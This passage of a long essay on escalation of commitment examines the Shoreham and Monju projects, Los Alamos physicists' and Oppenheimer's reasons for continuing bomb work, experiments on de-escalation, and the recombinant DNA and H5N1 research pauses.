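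The order of events is less certain than the temporal model implies. *Dynamics of Escalation of Commitment* contrasts that model with an "aggregate model," in which escalation depends on the weight of the behavioral causes relative to the economic ones. On this view, a project with powerful supporters could resist cancellation from the start. Monju fits the aggregate model quite well, since it was a national project with strong political support before construction began. Shoreham fits the temporal model better, because it began as a company's ordinary investment.

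### What cases like these can show

Ross and Staw chose Shoreham because it had gone badly wrong. Researchers who study only such projects will find warnings that leaders ignored, but leaders may have ignored the same warnings in projects that turned out well. Suppose that 60 troubled projects continue after their leaders dismiss bad news and ask for more time, and that 45 recover while 15 become disasters. A researcher who studies only the 15 will conclude that dismissing bad news leads to disaster, although three out of four leaders who did it were right to continue.

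Troubled projects that later succeeded are missing from these case studies but are easy to find. The film *Titanic* went far over its budget and then earned more than any film before it. Russia's BN-600, a sodium-cooled fast reactor like Monju, has produced electricity since 1980 despite more than 20 sodium leaks in its first two decades. A sodium leak alone was therefore not enough to show that Monju should close. The operator's record and the disappearance of the reactor's original purpose were better evidence.

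Projects that organizations abandoned too early are also missing, because they leave little to study and nobody sees the profit they would have made. Camerer and Weber describe experiments by Chip Heath in which people often refused to keep investing once the total would exceed their budget, even though continuing would have been profitable.

Knowing the outcome also distorts how people read the documents. Camerer and Weber note that after a bad outcome, the steps that led to it come easily to mind, and people overestimate how easily someone could have avoided it. A Shoreham manager who predicted in 1973 that demand for electricity would keep rising was repeating what most of the industry believed, but in a history written after 1989 the same forecast can look like self-deception.

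Defenders of case studies can fairly reply that no other method shows which reason for continuing came first and whether the next one appeared before or after it failed. In an experiment, students who read a story for ten minutes cannot sign a contract, hire a thousand people or promise a governor anything. Surveys record what managers say at one moment, often after they have settled on an explanation. Dated sources such as budgets, license applications and government plans are especially useful because people wrote them without knowing how the project would end. Official plans, for example, show Monju's change from a source of fuel to a center for waste research, so the evidence doesn't depend on anyone's memory.

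Finding contracts and political allies late in a failed project doesn't prove that they kept it going, because they accumulate in any long project, including successful ones. Comparing organizations that received the same news is a better test than a single case study, however detailed. American utilities canceled about a hundred reactors that they had ordered before the mid-1970s, many of them before construction was far along, while the Long Island company continued with its own. Several countries gave up breeder reactors when uranium stayed cheap, while Japan did not. If the utilities that continued had larger debts or more powerful allies than the ones that stopped, but similar prospects, the structural explanation would be much stronger.

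## What the nuclear weapons physicists said about why they continued

Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos when Germany's bomb program turned out to have failed. As far as anyone knows, no other scientist left for that reason, so historians trying to work out why the others stayed can compare them with only one person who reacted differently to the same news. They therefore have to rely heavily on the physicists' own explanations, most of which were given decades later. J. Robert Oppenheimer spoke of "technically sweet" problems while he was trying to keep his security clearance.

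### Why one man left and others stayed

Rotblat knew more about the German bomb effort than most of his colleagues did. According to an article in The New York Review of Books, an American intelligence team found evidence in Strasbourg in late 1944 that Germany had no large-scale bomb project. The writer presumes that General Groves passed this on to James Chadwick, who led the British scientists on the project. Rotblat said that hearing it from Chadwick made him decide to leave. Many people at Los Alamos probably heard nothing so definite until Germany surrendered in May 1945, so the question for them is why they kept working during the ten weeks between the surrender and the first test.

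By December 1944, Rotblat had also been asking for months what the bomb was for. Groves's remark in March about subduing the Soviet Union had shocked him, and the Danish physicist Niels Bohr sometimes talked with him about the danger of a nuclear arms race between East and West. Rotblat reasoned that if the Americans were taking so long, the Germans were unlikely to build a bomb first.

Rotblat could not tell anyone why he was leaving. The intelligence chief at Los Alamos had shown Chadwick a thick file accusing Rotblat of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the secrets of the bomb. Rotblat showed that the conversations and dates in it were false, and the chief admitted that the file was worthless but still forbade him to discuss his reasons. He agreed to say that he was worried about his wife, whom he had left in Poland, so his example couldn't influence his colleagues. Robert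 Wilson, a physicist who stayed, said some 35 years later that he didn't know of anyone who had left at the time.

Rotblat's colleagues most often told him they stayed out of curiosity. They wanted to find out whether their calculations and predictions would come true, and thought the debate about using the bomb should wait until after the test. Others were willing to put off the debate until the end of the war with Japan, because they believed the bomb would save many American lives. Some agreed that the project should have stopped but feared for their careers.

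People who did not join the debate until the test on July 16, 1945, had 21 days left before the United States bombed Hiroshima on August 6. Those who waited until the war ended could argue only about the bomb's use in future wars.

Rotblat gave these reasons only to explain why a minority of the scientists carried on, those he said had a social conscience. He thought that most of his colleagues had no moral scruples and were content to let others decide how to use their work. If he was right, the typical physicist at Los Alamos didn't struggle when the original reason for the project lapsed, because he didn't think the reasons for the project were his business.

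Rotblat gave no numbers and was not in a good position to count. He drew on some conversations from before he asked to leave and others from much later. Germany was still fighting during the earlier ones, so what people told him about continuing after its defeat must come mostly from the later ones, when they already knew about Hiroshima. By then, curiosity may have been a more comfortable explanation than ambition. The fear for careers is more believable because admitting it did the speaker no credit.

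The argument about American lives was a real one that Rotblat's colleagues could have weighed. In an interview published by the National Security Archive, Rotblat described the same gradual shift that the historian Alex Wellerstein noted, from deterring Germany to ending the war quickly. These purposes are almost opposites, because a deterrent has succeeded if nobody ever drops it, while a bomb meant to end a war quickly has to be dropped, or at least shown to the enemy. Nor could the scientists simply shift the purpose of deterrence from Germany to Japan, since according to the CERN Courier, it was common knowledge in the laboratory that Japan didn't have the resources to make an atomic bomb.

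Rotblat did not claim to be a better man than the colleagues who stayed. Writing 40 years later, he said he could not guarantee that he would behave differently in a similar situation, because he thought people abandon their morals once the fighting starts.

### "You just stop"

Some who stayed could recall no reason for continuing. The physicist Richard Feynman, in *Los Alamos From Below*, a talk he gave in 1975, said that he and his colleagues had started for a good reason and then worked very hard at something that was a pleasure and an excitement. He added, "And you stop thinking, you know; you just stop." In a television interview six years later, he called it immoral that he had not remembered his reason for starting and so never thought to reconsider when Germany was defeated.

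Rotblat's curious colleagues had at least decided to postpone the question. Feynman remembered making no such decision, and his stories from the laboratory show what occupied him instead. He ran a group that used IBM business machines to calculate how much energy the bomb would release. He took over from Stanley Frankel, who had set up the system and then caught what Feynman called the computer disease. Frankel neglected the group while he worked out how to make one machine print a table of arctangents automatically, although the laboratory already had such tables, and this set back work on the bomb. Fascination doesn't always push a project forward, because the most interesting problem may not be the one the project needs solved.

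The group's young Army technicians were excited instead by learning that they were fighting a war, as Feynman remembered it. They had finished three problems in nine months without being told what their numbers meant. After Feynman got permission to explain the project to them, they finished nine problems in three months. He gave the explanation all the credit, though the group had also just gained an attentive manager. Germany's surrender in May 1945 did not remove the technicians' purpose, because the war with Japan was still going on.

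Wilson, who had brought Feynman into the project, said in the documentary *The Day After Trinity* that he would like to think he would have walked away when Germany was defeated, and that he couldn't understand why he had not. The idea "simply was not in the air," he said. He compared himself and his colleagues to automatons programmed to do one thing. His wife, Jane, recalled in the second part of the film that he celebrated the victory in Europe euphorically, throwing garbage cans around at a party.

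Frank Oppenheimer, Robert's younger brother, helped prepare the test in the New Mexico desert. He said in *The Day After Trinity* that most of the fervor for the bomb had come from opposition to fascism in Germany, yet nobody slowed down when Germany surrendered. He also denied that they kept going because they understood the bomb's importance against Japan. "The machinery had caught us in its trap," he said, and they were anxious to make the bomb work. This is evidence that he, at least, did not continue in order to save American lives. He still thought the original reasons had been valid, but said it would have been good to stop a little sooner, perhaps after the German surrender.

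These memories are not quite consistent, because Wilson also described organizing a meeting at which the physicists discussed whether to go on with the work. It was called "The Impact of the Gadget on Civilization" (the "gadget" was the bomb). Robert Oppenheimer tried to talk him out of holding it but then came himself, along with perhaps 30 to 50 others. Oppenheimer argued that the countries then founding the United Nations ought to know that such a weapon was possible, so the laboratory should demonstrate one in time. The others agreed and went back to work as hard as they could.

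That reason did not last long either. Delegates signed the United Nations charter on June 26, 1945, three weeks before the test, without knowing about the bomb. The government kept the test itself secret too. There is no sign that anyone who had accepted Oppenheimer's argument stopped work as a result. However, the organization did not formally exist until October, so people could still hope that news of the bomb would influence how it worked.

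Others at Los Alamos thought they had nothing to reconsider. The physicist Freeman Dyson, who got to know many of them after the war, said in *The Day after Trinity* that some were very angry when Oppenheimer declared that physicists had "known sin." They saw the bomb as an honest piece of technical work to win the war, and themselves as no guiltier than anyone else who built weapons. People who had joined to defeat all the enemies of the United States still had that purpose in the summer of 1945, so their staying is not an example of escalation of commitment.

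The physicist Hans Bethe, who led the laboratory's theoretical division, told the 1954 board that he and his colleagues started to think about the moral implications only after the bombing of Japan. In the film he said he first felt fulfillment because the work had contributed to the war, then shock at what they had done, and then the conviction that nobody should do it again. Feynman remembered Wilson as an earlier exception. After the test, while everyone else was having parties and Feynman was sitting on a jeep playing the drums, he found Wilson moping because they had made something terrible.

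The project's laboratory in Chicago, which had worked out how to produce the material for the bomb, offers a partial comparison. One Los Alamos physicist recalled in Los Alamos Science (1983) that the Chicago scientists had finished their part some months before the test, which gave Leo Szilard, James Franck and several others there time to consider the political and moral issues. In June 1945 Szilard sent him a petition to sign and circulate. If the Chicago scientists thought harder about these issues because they were less busy, then absorption in the work explains some of the silence at Los Alamos. But the two laboratories also employed different people, and Szilard, who had strong political opinions, might have written petitions even if he had been busy.

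Wilson, Feynman and Frank Oppenheimer were all recalling events from 30 or more years earlier, and by then they knew about Hiroshima and the arms race. Wilson said he couldn't understand why he stayed, but he may have had a reason in 1945 that he no longer remembered. Their agreement is also weaker evidence than it seems, because they were friends and colleagues who had probably discussed the matter. Being swept along by the work is also a milder thing to confess than deliberately choosing to build a weapon for use on a city.

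However, what people did at the time supports them. According to the film's narrator, Los Alamos sped up and moved to a six-day week shortly after the Americans learned that the German effort had failed. Before the test, the physicists each bet a dollar on the size of the explosion. *In Any Light* (Galison and Bernstein, 1989), a history based on letters and official papers, concludes that virtually no scientist challenged the development of the atomic bomb before Germany's defeat. It describes a project that began in fear of a race with the Nazis and acquired a larger momentum. By 1945 the project's scientists were also exploring basic nuclear physics and recommending bigger weapons to keep the peace after the war.

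### The advisers who said no

After the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, some American scientists, including Edward Teller, called for a crash program to build a hydrogen bomb, then known as the "Super." The Atomic Energy Commission consulted its scientific advisers, chaired by Oppenheimer. At the end of October the General Advisory Committee (1949) recommended against an all-out effort, and the eight members present at the meeting all hoped the world could avoid the weapon altogether.

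The members of the Atomic Energy Commission's General Advisory Committee disagreed in 1949 about how firmly the United States should renounce the hydrogen bomb. Six of them, including Oppenheimer, thought nobody should ever produce one. They wrote that its dangers to mankind "wholly outweigh any military advantage" and that it might become a weapon of genocide. Fermi and Rabi condemned the bomb just as strongly, but proposed that the United States invite other nations to join a pledge not to develop it.

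The majority also thought it far from certain that the Soviets would produce such a weapon within a decade, and they didn't think American work on one would deter them. They argued that if the Soviets ever used one, the United States could retaliate just as effectively with its large stock of atomic bombs.

The committee rejected the hydrogen bomb even though its members estimated that a determined effort had a better than even chance of success within five years. In Polenberg's edition of the 1954 hearing, Oppenheimer told the board that the committee had objected because it disliked the weapon, not because it doubted that anyone could make one. The members did not oppose nuclear weapons in general, and the same report urged the Commission to look into producing more material for atomic bombs and to work harder on making them usable on the battlefield.

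Technical judgments mattered more than Oppenheimer's summary implies. In 1949 the General Advisory Committee wrote that its reasons for opposing the hydrogen bomb came largely from the technical nature of the weapon. Some concerned its danger, since nothing in principle limited the size of the explosion. Others were practical, since nobody could be sure that a design worked without building and testing it, and nobody could estimate the cost. A member could therefore oppose the bomb because it was evil, because it was a doubtful investment, or both, without deciding which objection mattered more.

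President Truman, not the advisers, made the final decision. According to the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949*, the Commission usually decided on new weapons itself after consulting the Defense Department, but it considered this question too large to settle alone and referred it to Truman. On January 31, 1950, he announced that the United States would try to build the weapon.

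### Princeton, June 1951

Work on the hydrogen bomb went badly for the next year. In *Testimony in the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*, Bethe told the board that new calculations at Los Alamos had shown the optimism of 1949 to be very shaky, and that adding more people would not have helped. He had publicly criticized the program in early 1950. When he started working on it that summer, he mainly hoped to prove that a hydrogen bomb was impossible, which he thought would give the United States the greatest possible security.

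Unlike most people who join a hazardous project, Bethe wanted his to fail, so neither a wish to finish the weapon nor an investment in it can explain why he began. But if he found a way to make the weapon work, he would be one of the people best able to build it.

Bethe credited Teller with finding a way to build the hydrogen bomb in early 1951 and called his idea a stroke of genius, though historians usually also credit the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam. Teller presented the idea in Princeton at the June meeting that Gordon Dean had called. Dean told the 1954 board that by the end of the meeting everyone at the table was enthusiastic, including Oppenheimer, and that within four days he had committed the Commission to a new plant.

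Before the new idea, the scientists had plenty to do, but as Oppenheimer put it, there was "no program of which you could see the end." Each calculation made the old approach look worse, and nobody knew what to try instead. The idea changed the mood because it gave them a list of tasks that good engineers could expect to complete. Critics could also no longer argue that the program was scientific nonsense, so the people who disliked the weapon lost their most useful allies.

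### What Oppenheimer meant by "sweet"

Oppenheimer used the word "sweet" at least three times in four days of testimony. On April 13, 1954, he told his own lawyer he couldn't imagine that his committee's 1949 report would have had the same tone if the committee had known then what it learned by early 1951. When scientists find something "technically sweet," he explained, they "go ahead and do it" and leave the argument about its use until the work has succeeded. He said the atomic bomb had gone the same way, and he didn't think anybody had opposed making it.

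Three days later he described the 1949 program as a tortured thing that one could well argue did not make much technical sense, so one could also argue against wanting it. The 1951 program, he said, was "technically so sweet that you could not argue about that." That left the military, political and human problem of what to do with the weapon once the country had it.

The third use came when Roger Robb, the Commission's lawyer, cross-examined Oppenheimer about his moral qualms. Oppenheimer said he had always thought the hydrogen bomb a dreadful weapon, although he admired it technically as a "sweet and lovely and beautiful job." By his own account, the appeal of the design did not make him forget the danger.

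Oppenheimer used "technically sweet" to describe a habit of building first and arguing afterward. People often use the phrase more broadly, for scientists who are so fascinated that they carry on when they should stop. Oppenheimer did not mention the disappearance of the German threat, and the reason for the hydrogen bomb had not lapsed in 1951, because the Soviet Union still had the atomic bomb that had prompted the program. The colleagues who told Rotblat that the debate should wait until after the test come closest to what he meant. Their original reason for building the bomb had lapsed, but they gave curiosity as their reason for waiting.

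Oppenheimer's own examples don't perfectly fit his rule of building first and arguing afterward either. If Wilson remembered correctly, Oppenheimer had attended a meeting in 1945 about whether to go on with the atomic bomb, and the physicists argued about the hydrogen bomb in 1949 before anyone knew how to build it. Galison and Bernstein point out that the moral and political debate in 1949 went much further than any during the building of the atomic bomb. Oppenheimer could answer that the physicists argued in 1949 because the hydrogen bomb was not yet sweet. But then his rule rests on one weapon that nobody seriously debated before the test and another that became attractive after the President had ordered it.

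Dyson described the attraction of the weapons more vividly in *The Day after Trinity*. He had felt the "glitter of nuclear weapons" himself, and called it irresistible to anyone who comes to them as a scientist. He was tempted by having the energy that fuels the stars at his command, and by lifting a million tons of rock into the sky. That is an attraction to power, which a clumsy bomb would offer as well as an elegant one. Dean and Bethe stressed that the 1951 idea looked as if it would work. Successful weapons usually combine elegance, power and a good chance of success, so we can't tell from the physicists' testimony which of these persuaded them.

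### Why a better design should change a moral judgment

The advisers' change of mind is harder to explain than Oppenheimer made it sound. In 1949 they wrote that a working hydrogen bomb would do more harm than good. On that view, a design more likely to work made the project worse, because the harm would come from the bomb working (see the theory section). Either something else must have changed, or their objection had never been as firm as it looked.

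Bethe gave the best reason for continuing. One of Oppenheimer's lawyers asked him whether the new idea for a hydrogen bomb would have changed his attitude in 1949, and Bethe said that it might have. Once hydrogen bombs were very likely possible, he felt that the United States should have them first. Although American physicists had not told the Soviet Union anything, they had learned that the weapon was physically possible and that able people could work out how to build it, and the Soviet Union also had able physicists.

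An invented example shows how much can depend on this forecast. Suppose the harm to the world is 0 if neither country has the weapon, 30 if only the United States has it, 60 if both do, and 100 if only the Soviet Union does. Suppose also that the United States will succeed if it tries. If the chance of a Soviet weapon is 20%, the expected harm from holding back is

0.2 × 100 = 20

and the expected harm from building is

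0.2 × 60 + 0.8 × 30 = 36

so the United States should hold back. If the chance of a Soviet weapon rises to 80%, holding back has an expected harm of 80 and building has one of 54, so it should build. Someone could change sides in this way without finding the design attractive at all.

But this argument depends on two judgments, both of which the committee had rejected. The first is that American restraint would not slow the Soviet Union. If restraint would cut the Soviet chance from 80% to 40%, the expected harm of restraint would fall to 40, which is better than 54. Oppenheimer told the board that he and his colleagues had thought Soviet weapons work was quite imitative, so the United States should not set the pace. By 1954 he thought that stopping the Soviets "probably lay wholly beyond our power."

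The second judgment is that facing a Soviet hydrogen bomb without having one would be much worse than both countries having one. The committee's majority thought atomic bombs would be enough for retaliation. If they were right, the harm of facing a Soviet hydrogen bomb without one should be about 60 instead of 100. Holding back then has an expected harm of 48 when the Soviet chance is 80%, which is less than the 54 for building the bomb. A promising design does not refute the majority's argument unless one also rejects the majority's claim about retaliation.

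Politics had also changed by June 1951. The United States had been fighting in Korea for a year, and a physicist might reasonably have become more worried about Soviet intentions.

The President's decision probably explains even more. Oppenheimer told the board that, in the committee's later reports on the program, the moral, ethical and political issues were "never again mentioned." He was talking about every report after the one in October 1949. The new idea came more than a year later, and until then the program was going badly and nobody could have called it sweet. The silence therefore began when Truman decided, although people sometimes quote Oppenheimer's remark as proof that a beautiful design made everyone ignore their conscience. Oppenheimer also said that the committee no longer questioned the decisions under which it was working. Bethe added that Truman had ordered the committee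 not to discuss its reasons, and that Oppenheimer obeyed so strictly that he would not talk to Bethe about policy at all.

Under questioning by Robb, Oppenheimer distinguished his role running a laboratory from his role advising the government. At Los Alamos, he said, "I would have done anything that I was asked to do," including making bombs of a different shape, if he had thought it technically feasible. Rotblat said much the same of most of his colleagues, who left it to others to decide how their work was used. A scientist with this attitude doesn't need to find a weapon fascinating to work on it.

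Galison and Bernstein use wartime letters and official reports to show that his opinions had also changed several times before the Princeton meeting. The summary of their account below includes the events that came before each change.

| Period | Oppenheimer's position on the hydrogen bomb | What had happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1944 to mid-1945 | Gave it low priority during the war but urged vigorous work on it afterward | The laboratory had found serious problems with the design |
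| Late 1945 | Opposed it on moral grounds | The United States had bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki |
| 1947 to September 1949 | Supported the Commission's work on it, despite some doubts | He had become a senior government adviser |
| October 1949 | Opposed an all-out program | The Soviet Union had tested an atomic bomb, and others had proposed a crash program |
| From June 1951 | Welcomed the new approach | Truman had ordered the program, and Teller had presented a promising design |

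Only the last of these changes of opinion followed a technical breakthrough. Oppenheimer supported the weapon in 1944, when the design was in trouble. He turned against it in late 1945, months after a panel he sat on had reported good reason to expect success. Fermi changed sides about as often. If the quality of the design had been the main influence on these men, their opinions should have followed it more closely.

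Teller is more likely to have continued because of the problem itself. He spent nearly all of the last year of the war on the hydrogen bomb, although Bethe wanted his help with the atomic bomb and the laboratory did not expect to build a hydrogen bomb before the war ended. Wartime urgency cannot explain this, because it favored work on the atomic bomb. But Teller also had a political argument, and he was the most consistent supporter of the hydrogen bomb among the leading scientists. In October 1945 he wrote to Fermi that if the weapon was possible, they could not prevent it. It is hard to tell whether this belief came from his love of the problem or was partly the reason for it.

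### A witness with something to lose

Oppenheimer's explanation also served his defense. The government had charged him with opposing the hydrogen bomb and slowing it down, and Robb wanted to show that Oppenheimer's moral scruples had appeared suspiciously late. If no good idea had existed before 1951, and everyone welcomed the idea when it came, then nobody's reluctance had harmed the country. Dean and Bethe, who testified on his side, therefore shared his interest in making the contrast between 1949 and 1951 as sharp as possible. Galison and Bernstein warn that relying too heavily on the hearing turns the history into a contest between two unchanging camps.

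His change of heart may still have been real. Some of what he said did him no good, such as his admission that he had argued on both sides of dropping the bomb on Japan and had "terrible" scruples about the dead. He also warned the board that other members of his committee might disagree with him about how they would have reacted to a better design.

Honest testimony at the hearing could also be mistaken. Oppenheimer testified that the chemist Glenn Seaborg, who had missed the October 1949 meeting, had not given his views beforehand. Robb then produced a letter from Seaborg, found in Oppenheimer's files and dated two weeks before the meeting. Seaborg wrote that he deplored the prospect of a huge effort on the weapon, but that he would need to hear good arguments before he had the courage to recommend against it. Oppenheimer agreed that he must have received the letter and said he had forgotten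 it.

Seaborg's letter is a better guide to the mood of 1949 than any of the 1954 testimony about that year, because he wrote it in 1949, before there was a workable design or a presidential order, and before anyone faced charges. He was uneasy about the weapon but more uneasy about refusing to pursue it, and the reason he gave was that the United States might already be behind in a race.

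## What has got projects stopped: experiments and cases

Glenn Seaborg wrote in 1949 that he would need good arguments before he had the courage to recommend against the hydrogen bomb. Much of the advice on de-escalation (reducing or ending commitment to a course of action) is meant to reduce the courage such a recommendation takes. An employer can promise not to punish people if a project fails, agree in advance on the results that would end it, or let somebody else decide whether to continue. Researchers have tested all of these ideas, nearly always on projects that were failing.

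### Accountability and blame

Simonson and Staw (1992), in *Deescalation Strategies*, compared several techniques and reported that three worked best: making a bad outcome less threatening to the person responsible, setting a minimum target and changing course if the project missed it, and judging people on how they made a decision instead of how it turned out. The reasoning behind the third is that a manager whose reputation depends on the result needs the project to recover, whereas one who has to explain her thinking has a reason to look at the evidence.

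That third finding has not held up. Schulz-Hardt, Rollwage and colleagues (2021), in *Effects of process and outcome accountability on escalating commitment*, set out to extend it and first repeated the experiment with materials and procedures as close to the original as possible. It made no difference whether people expected to answer for their process or for their results. The researchers again found no difference in a second experiment with more participants and a stronger version of the treatment. In two related experiments, Schulz-Hardt and Rollwage (2023), in *Does holding decision-makers accountable make them less loss averse?*, found no effect of accountability on people's dislike of losses.

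The replication didn't cover minimum targets or less threatening failure. The idea of making failure less threatening had already run into trouble in 1989, in the engineering firm where Dunegan and colleagues tested advice from the student experiments. Staw and his colleague Jerry Ross had suggested telling a manager whose project has gone wrong that her decision was a good one at the time, so that she would feel free to drop it. Dunegan and colleagues tried this on 123 employees, about 70% of them in technical jobs. Each imagined running a division that had set aside $100,000 to win a large sale. It had spent $60,000, and the customer now seemed likely to buy from a competitor. The employees could keep the other $40,000, or spend it for a 20% chance of getting the whole $100,000 back. On average the gamble was worth

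0.2 × $100,000 − $40,000 = −$20,000

so the forward-looking rule favored stopping.

Some employees read that they had approved the spending themselves and had shown good judgment, and 21 out of 31 of them took the gamble. Others read that they had approved it but had shown poor judgment, and that people might see the loss as a disaster. Of these, 9 out of 29 took the gamble. Reassurance did the opposite of what Staw and Ross had hoped. The reassured employees also thought spending more was less risky than the others did. A manager who hears that her judgment is sound has some reason to trust her feeling that she can still save the sale.

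The experiment changed the wording of the choice along with the reassurance, so reassured employees read about gains and blamed employees read about losses. But prospect theory predicts that people gamble more when they think about losses, so the wording should have worked against the result.

I wouldn't conclude that organizations should blame people more.

In a real firm, people who expect blame have a reason to hide bad news, as the managers of nearly finished projects did in *The Consequences of Completion*. The employees in this experiment could not hide any, because everyone read the same accurate facts.

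### Deciding in advance

A minimum target works because people make part of the decision before they have much to defend. They can't foresee everything when they set it, though, so a sales target might lead a company to drop a good product because of one bad winter.

Doerflinger, Martiny-Huenger and Gollwitzer (2017), in *Planning to deliberate thoroughly*, had people commit in advance to thinking carefully in a specified situation, without committing to any particular choice. In the first of three experiments, 83 people did a version of Staw's task with 8 million euros to divide. Half of them first wrote down three times, "If the situation looks unfavorable, then I will deliberate thoroughly!" Those who made this plan and then got bad news gave the failing division less on average than the other three groups taken together, a medium-sized difference. But the standard test of whether the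 plan worked better after bad news than after good news showed no significant difference (p = 0.57). Doerflinger and colleagues accept that the plan may have made people readier to change their minds whatever the news.

The other two experiments used a poker game similar to the one described earlier, played for small cash payments. Players started each round with 310 points and paid a rising price for each new card. By the last card a player had spent 150 points, and could keep the remaining 160 or bet them for a prize of 620. Ignoring ties, the last bet is worthwhile if the chance of winning is above 160/620, or about 26%.

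In the second experiment, 63 people planned either to deliberate or to decide "quickly and spontaneously" when things looked bad. Those who planned to deliberate followed the odds more closely. Because this could mean either that planning to deliberate helps or that planning to be spontaneous hurts, the third experiment, with 102 people, added a group with no such plan. In the researchers' fitted model, a typical player facing a 90% chance of losing bought the next card about 65% of the time with a plan to deliberate, and about 74% of the time with no plan or a plan to be spontaneous. The reported test compares the deliberators only with the spontaneous players, and the difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048).

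Players who had planned to deliberate thoroughly took only 3.37 seconds per decision on average, compared with 3.15 seconds for players with no plan. A project review lasts longer, so the effect could be larger in real life, but nobody has shown that it is.

Doerflinger and colleagues describe two earlier studies relevant to writing such a plan. In 2007, Henderson, Gollwitzer and Oettingen had people plan what to do if they got disappointing feedback on a test. Those who planned to switch strategies did so even when their scores had recently been improving, while those who planned to think about how the strategy was going switched only when the recent trend was also bad. In 2015, Wieber, Thürmer and Gollwitzer had groups play city councilors funding a new kindergarten. Groups that had planned to judge the project as neutral observers, not responsible for earlier decisions, put less money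 into it after bad news.

All of these plans begin with bad news about performance, and the physicists at Los Alamos had no such news in the winter of 1944. A useful plan for them would have had to name the reason for the work, for example "if we learn that Germany has no bomb, we will meet within a week and decide whether to go on." Somebody would also have had to make sure the team heard the news about Germany.

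### Putting someone else in charge

The most common advice is to give the decision to someone who didn't start the project. In Dunegan's experiment at an engineering firm, this alone made little difference. Of the 60 employees who read that they had approved the spending, 30 continued, as did 26 of the 58 who read that a predecessor had approved it.

Dunegan and colleagues also asked each employee for the lowest chance of success at which they would spend the $40,000. If success brings back $100,000, the right answer is 40%. People who had inherited the project said about 40% on average, after either praise or criticism of their predecessor. People who had approved the spending themselves said 29% after praise and 49% after criticism. On this measure, the newcomers' advantage was that praise or criticism of the past swayed them less. Individual answers varied widely, though, and almost half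 of the newcomers were willing to spend the money at a 20% chance of success.

A successor may also like the project as much as the person she replaces. In the experiments reported in *Preference-based escalation* (Schulz-Hardt, Thurow-Kröning and Frey, 2009), such successors reinvested about as much as the original decision-makers. In the *Vicarious Entrapment* experiments, successors put more into a failing project when they felt a connection to the first decision-maker, for example because they had tried to see things from his point of view. Replacing the director of a weapons program with his deputy is therefore unlikely to change much.

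Schultze and Schulz-Hardt (2022) tested the advice to reassign responsibility in *Does change of responsibility reduce escalating commitment?* and got mixed results. In the first of their two experiments, they found no evidence that the effect was stable over time. Chulkov and Barron cite the paper as a reason to doubt that reassigning responsibility helps. It would make sense for the effect to fade, because a newcomer who approves the next payment then has her own decision to defend.

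Field studies are more encouraging. McNamara, Moon and Bromiley (2002), in *Banking on commitment*, examined commercial lending, where a lender may be tempted to keep supporting a borrower who is unlikely to repay. Escalation was weaker when the organization monitored lenders more closely or moved the decision to someone else. But some lenders, who seem to have anticipated the intervention, resisted marking a borrower as a higher risk and then increased their commitment to that borrower.

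This result matters for hazardous work because it comes from real decisions by professionals. If a bad rating brings in supervisors, the rater has a reason to give a good one. A laboratory that must send "any sign of serious danger" to an outside panel has the same problem if the laboratory itself decides what counts as a sign. Random inspections, or ratings by people who gain nothing from the project, would be harder to evade.

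Chulkov and Barron tested their reputation model on much larger organizations, using records of 3,061 American companies between 1992 and 2017. They examined whether companies reported new "discontinued operations," the accounting term for parts of a business that have been closed or sold, after a chief executive left. Companies began a new series of these in about 6% of years. The figure rose by about 2.3 percentage points after an unplanned departure, meaning a resignation, a firing or a retirement before 60. The company's return on assets relative to its industry was also about 4 points lower in the results it published after the executive had gone.

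This fits the idea that some executives keep bad projects going and leave before the bad news comes out. Few resigning executives found another top job within the sample, but about two thirds of those who did found it within two years, for 86% more pay on average.

There are other explanations. A board may fire an executive because it has already decided to close a division. A new executive also has reason to close operations quickly, while people will still blame her predecessor for the losses. Chulkov and Barron mention that changes in a company's market could make good investments unsuitable and lead to both the departure and the closures.

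Deaths and illnesses give a cleaner test, since an executive doesn't fall ill because of a failing division. If a new executive were enough to end bad projects, closures should increase after these departures too. Chulkov and Barron found no reliable increase, but they had only 127 such cases, and the estimate is compatible with anything from a fall of about 2.5 points to a rise of about 3.7, a range that includes the effect of unplanned departures. They also found no reliable increase after the 2,015 planned successions. Planned successors tend to make fewer big changes, perhaps because companies choose people who agree with the existing plans.

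### Recombinant DNA, 1974–75

When scientists have halted their own work because it might be dangerous, the call to stop has usually come from insiders, often leaders of the field. The best-known example is the halt in research on recombinant DNA, which scientists make by joining genetic material from different organisms.

In 1971 the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg planned to put DNA from a monkey virus, which causes tumors in some animals, into a type of bacterium that lives in the human gut. Another biologist, Robert Pollack, heard about the plan and telephoned to object. Berg consulted colleagues, could not rule out the danger, and put the experiment off. In 1973, Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer showed how to splice genes and copy them in bacteria by a method that many laboratories could use.

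In July 1974, Berg and ten colleagues, including Cohen and Boyer, published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone the two kinds of experiment that worried them most. As far as anyone knows, scientists complied. In February 1975, about 150 people met at Asilomar, a conference center in California, and ended the general halt after about seven months. They agreed that most of the work could go ahead with precautions that matched the danger, but that the riskiest experiments should wait.

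Scientists gave up fairly little by stopping. The recombinant DNA technique was about a year old, and Genentech, the first company built on it, was not founded until 1976. Scientists could still do plenty of interesting work with genes that nobody feared, and they expected to return to the postponed experiments. The main safeguard, breeding bacteria too weak to survive outside a laboratory, was also work that biologists could enjoy.

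The scientists at Asilomar did not agree easily. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, now argued against the restrictions. Lawyers warned the scientists that they could be liable if someone got hurt, which seems to have helped persuade them. The American government issued rules in 1976 and soon began to relax them, because the experiments proved much safer than people had feared.

The episode shows only that scientists will postpone work they badly want to do, since nobody asked them to abandon it. Berg doubted that such a pause would be easy to repeat. He wrote in *Nature* in 2008 that most of the researchers in the 1970s had worked at public institutions and could speak freely, whereas many of their successors had commercial interests to consider.

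### Bird flu, 2012–13

H5N1 is a strain of bird flu that rarely infects people but has killed about half of those known to have caught it. In 2011, teams led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin reported that they had made versions that could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. The teams wanted to know whether the virus could ever cause a pandemic. Critics feared an accident or misuse of the results, and an American advisory board recommended that the journals leave out important details.

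In January 2012, 39 flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced a 60-day pause in this kind of work, which they later extended to about a year. Both papers came out in full during the pause, after the board had changed its mind. In January 2013, the researchers declared the pause over in countries that had settled their safety rules.

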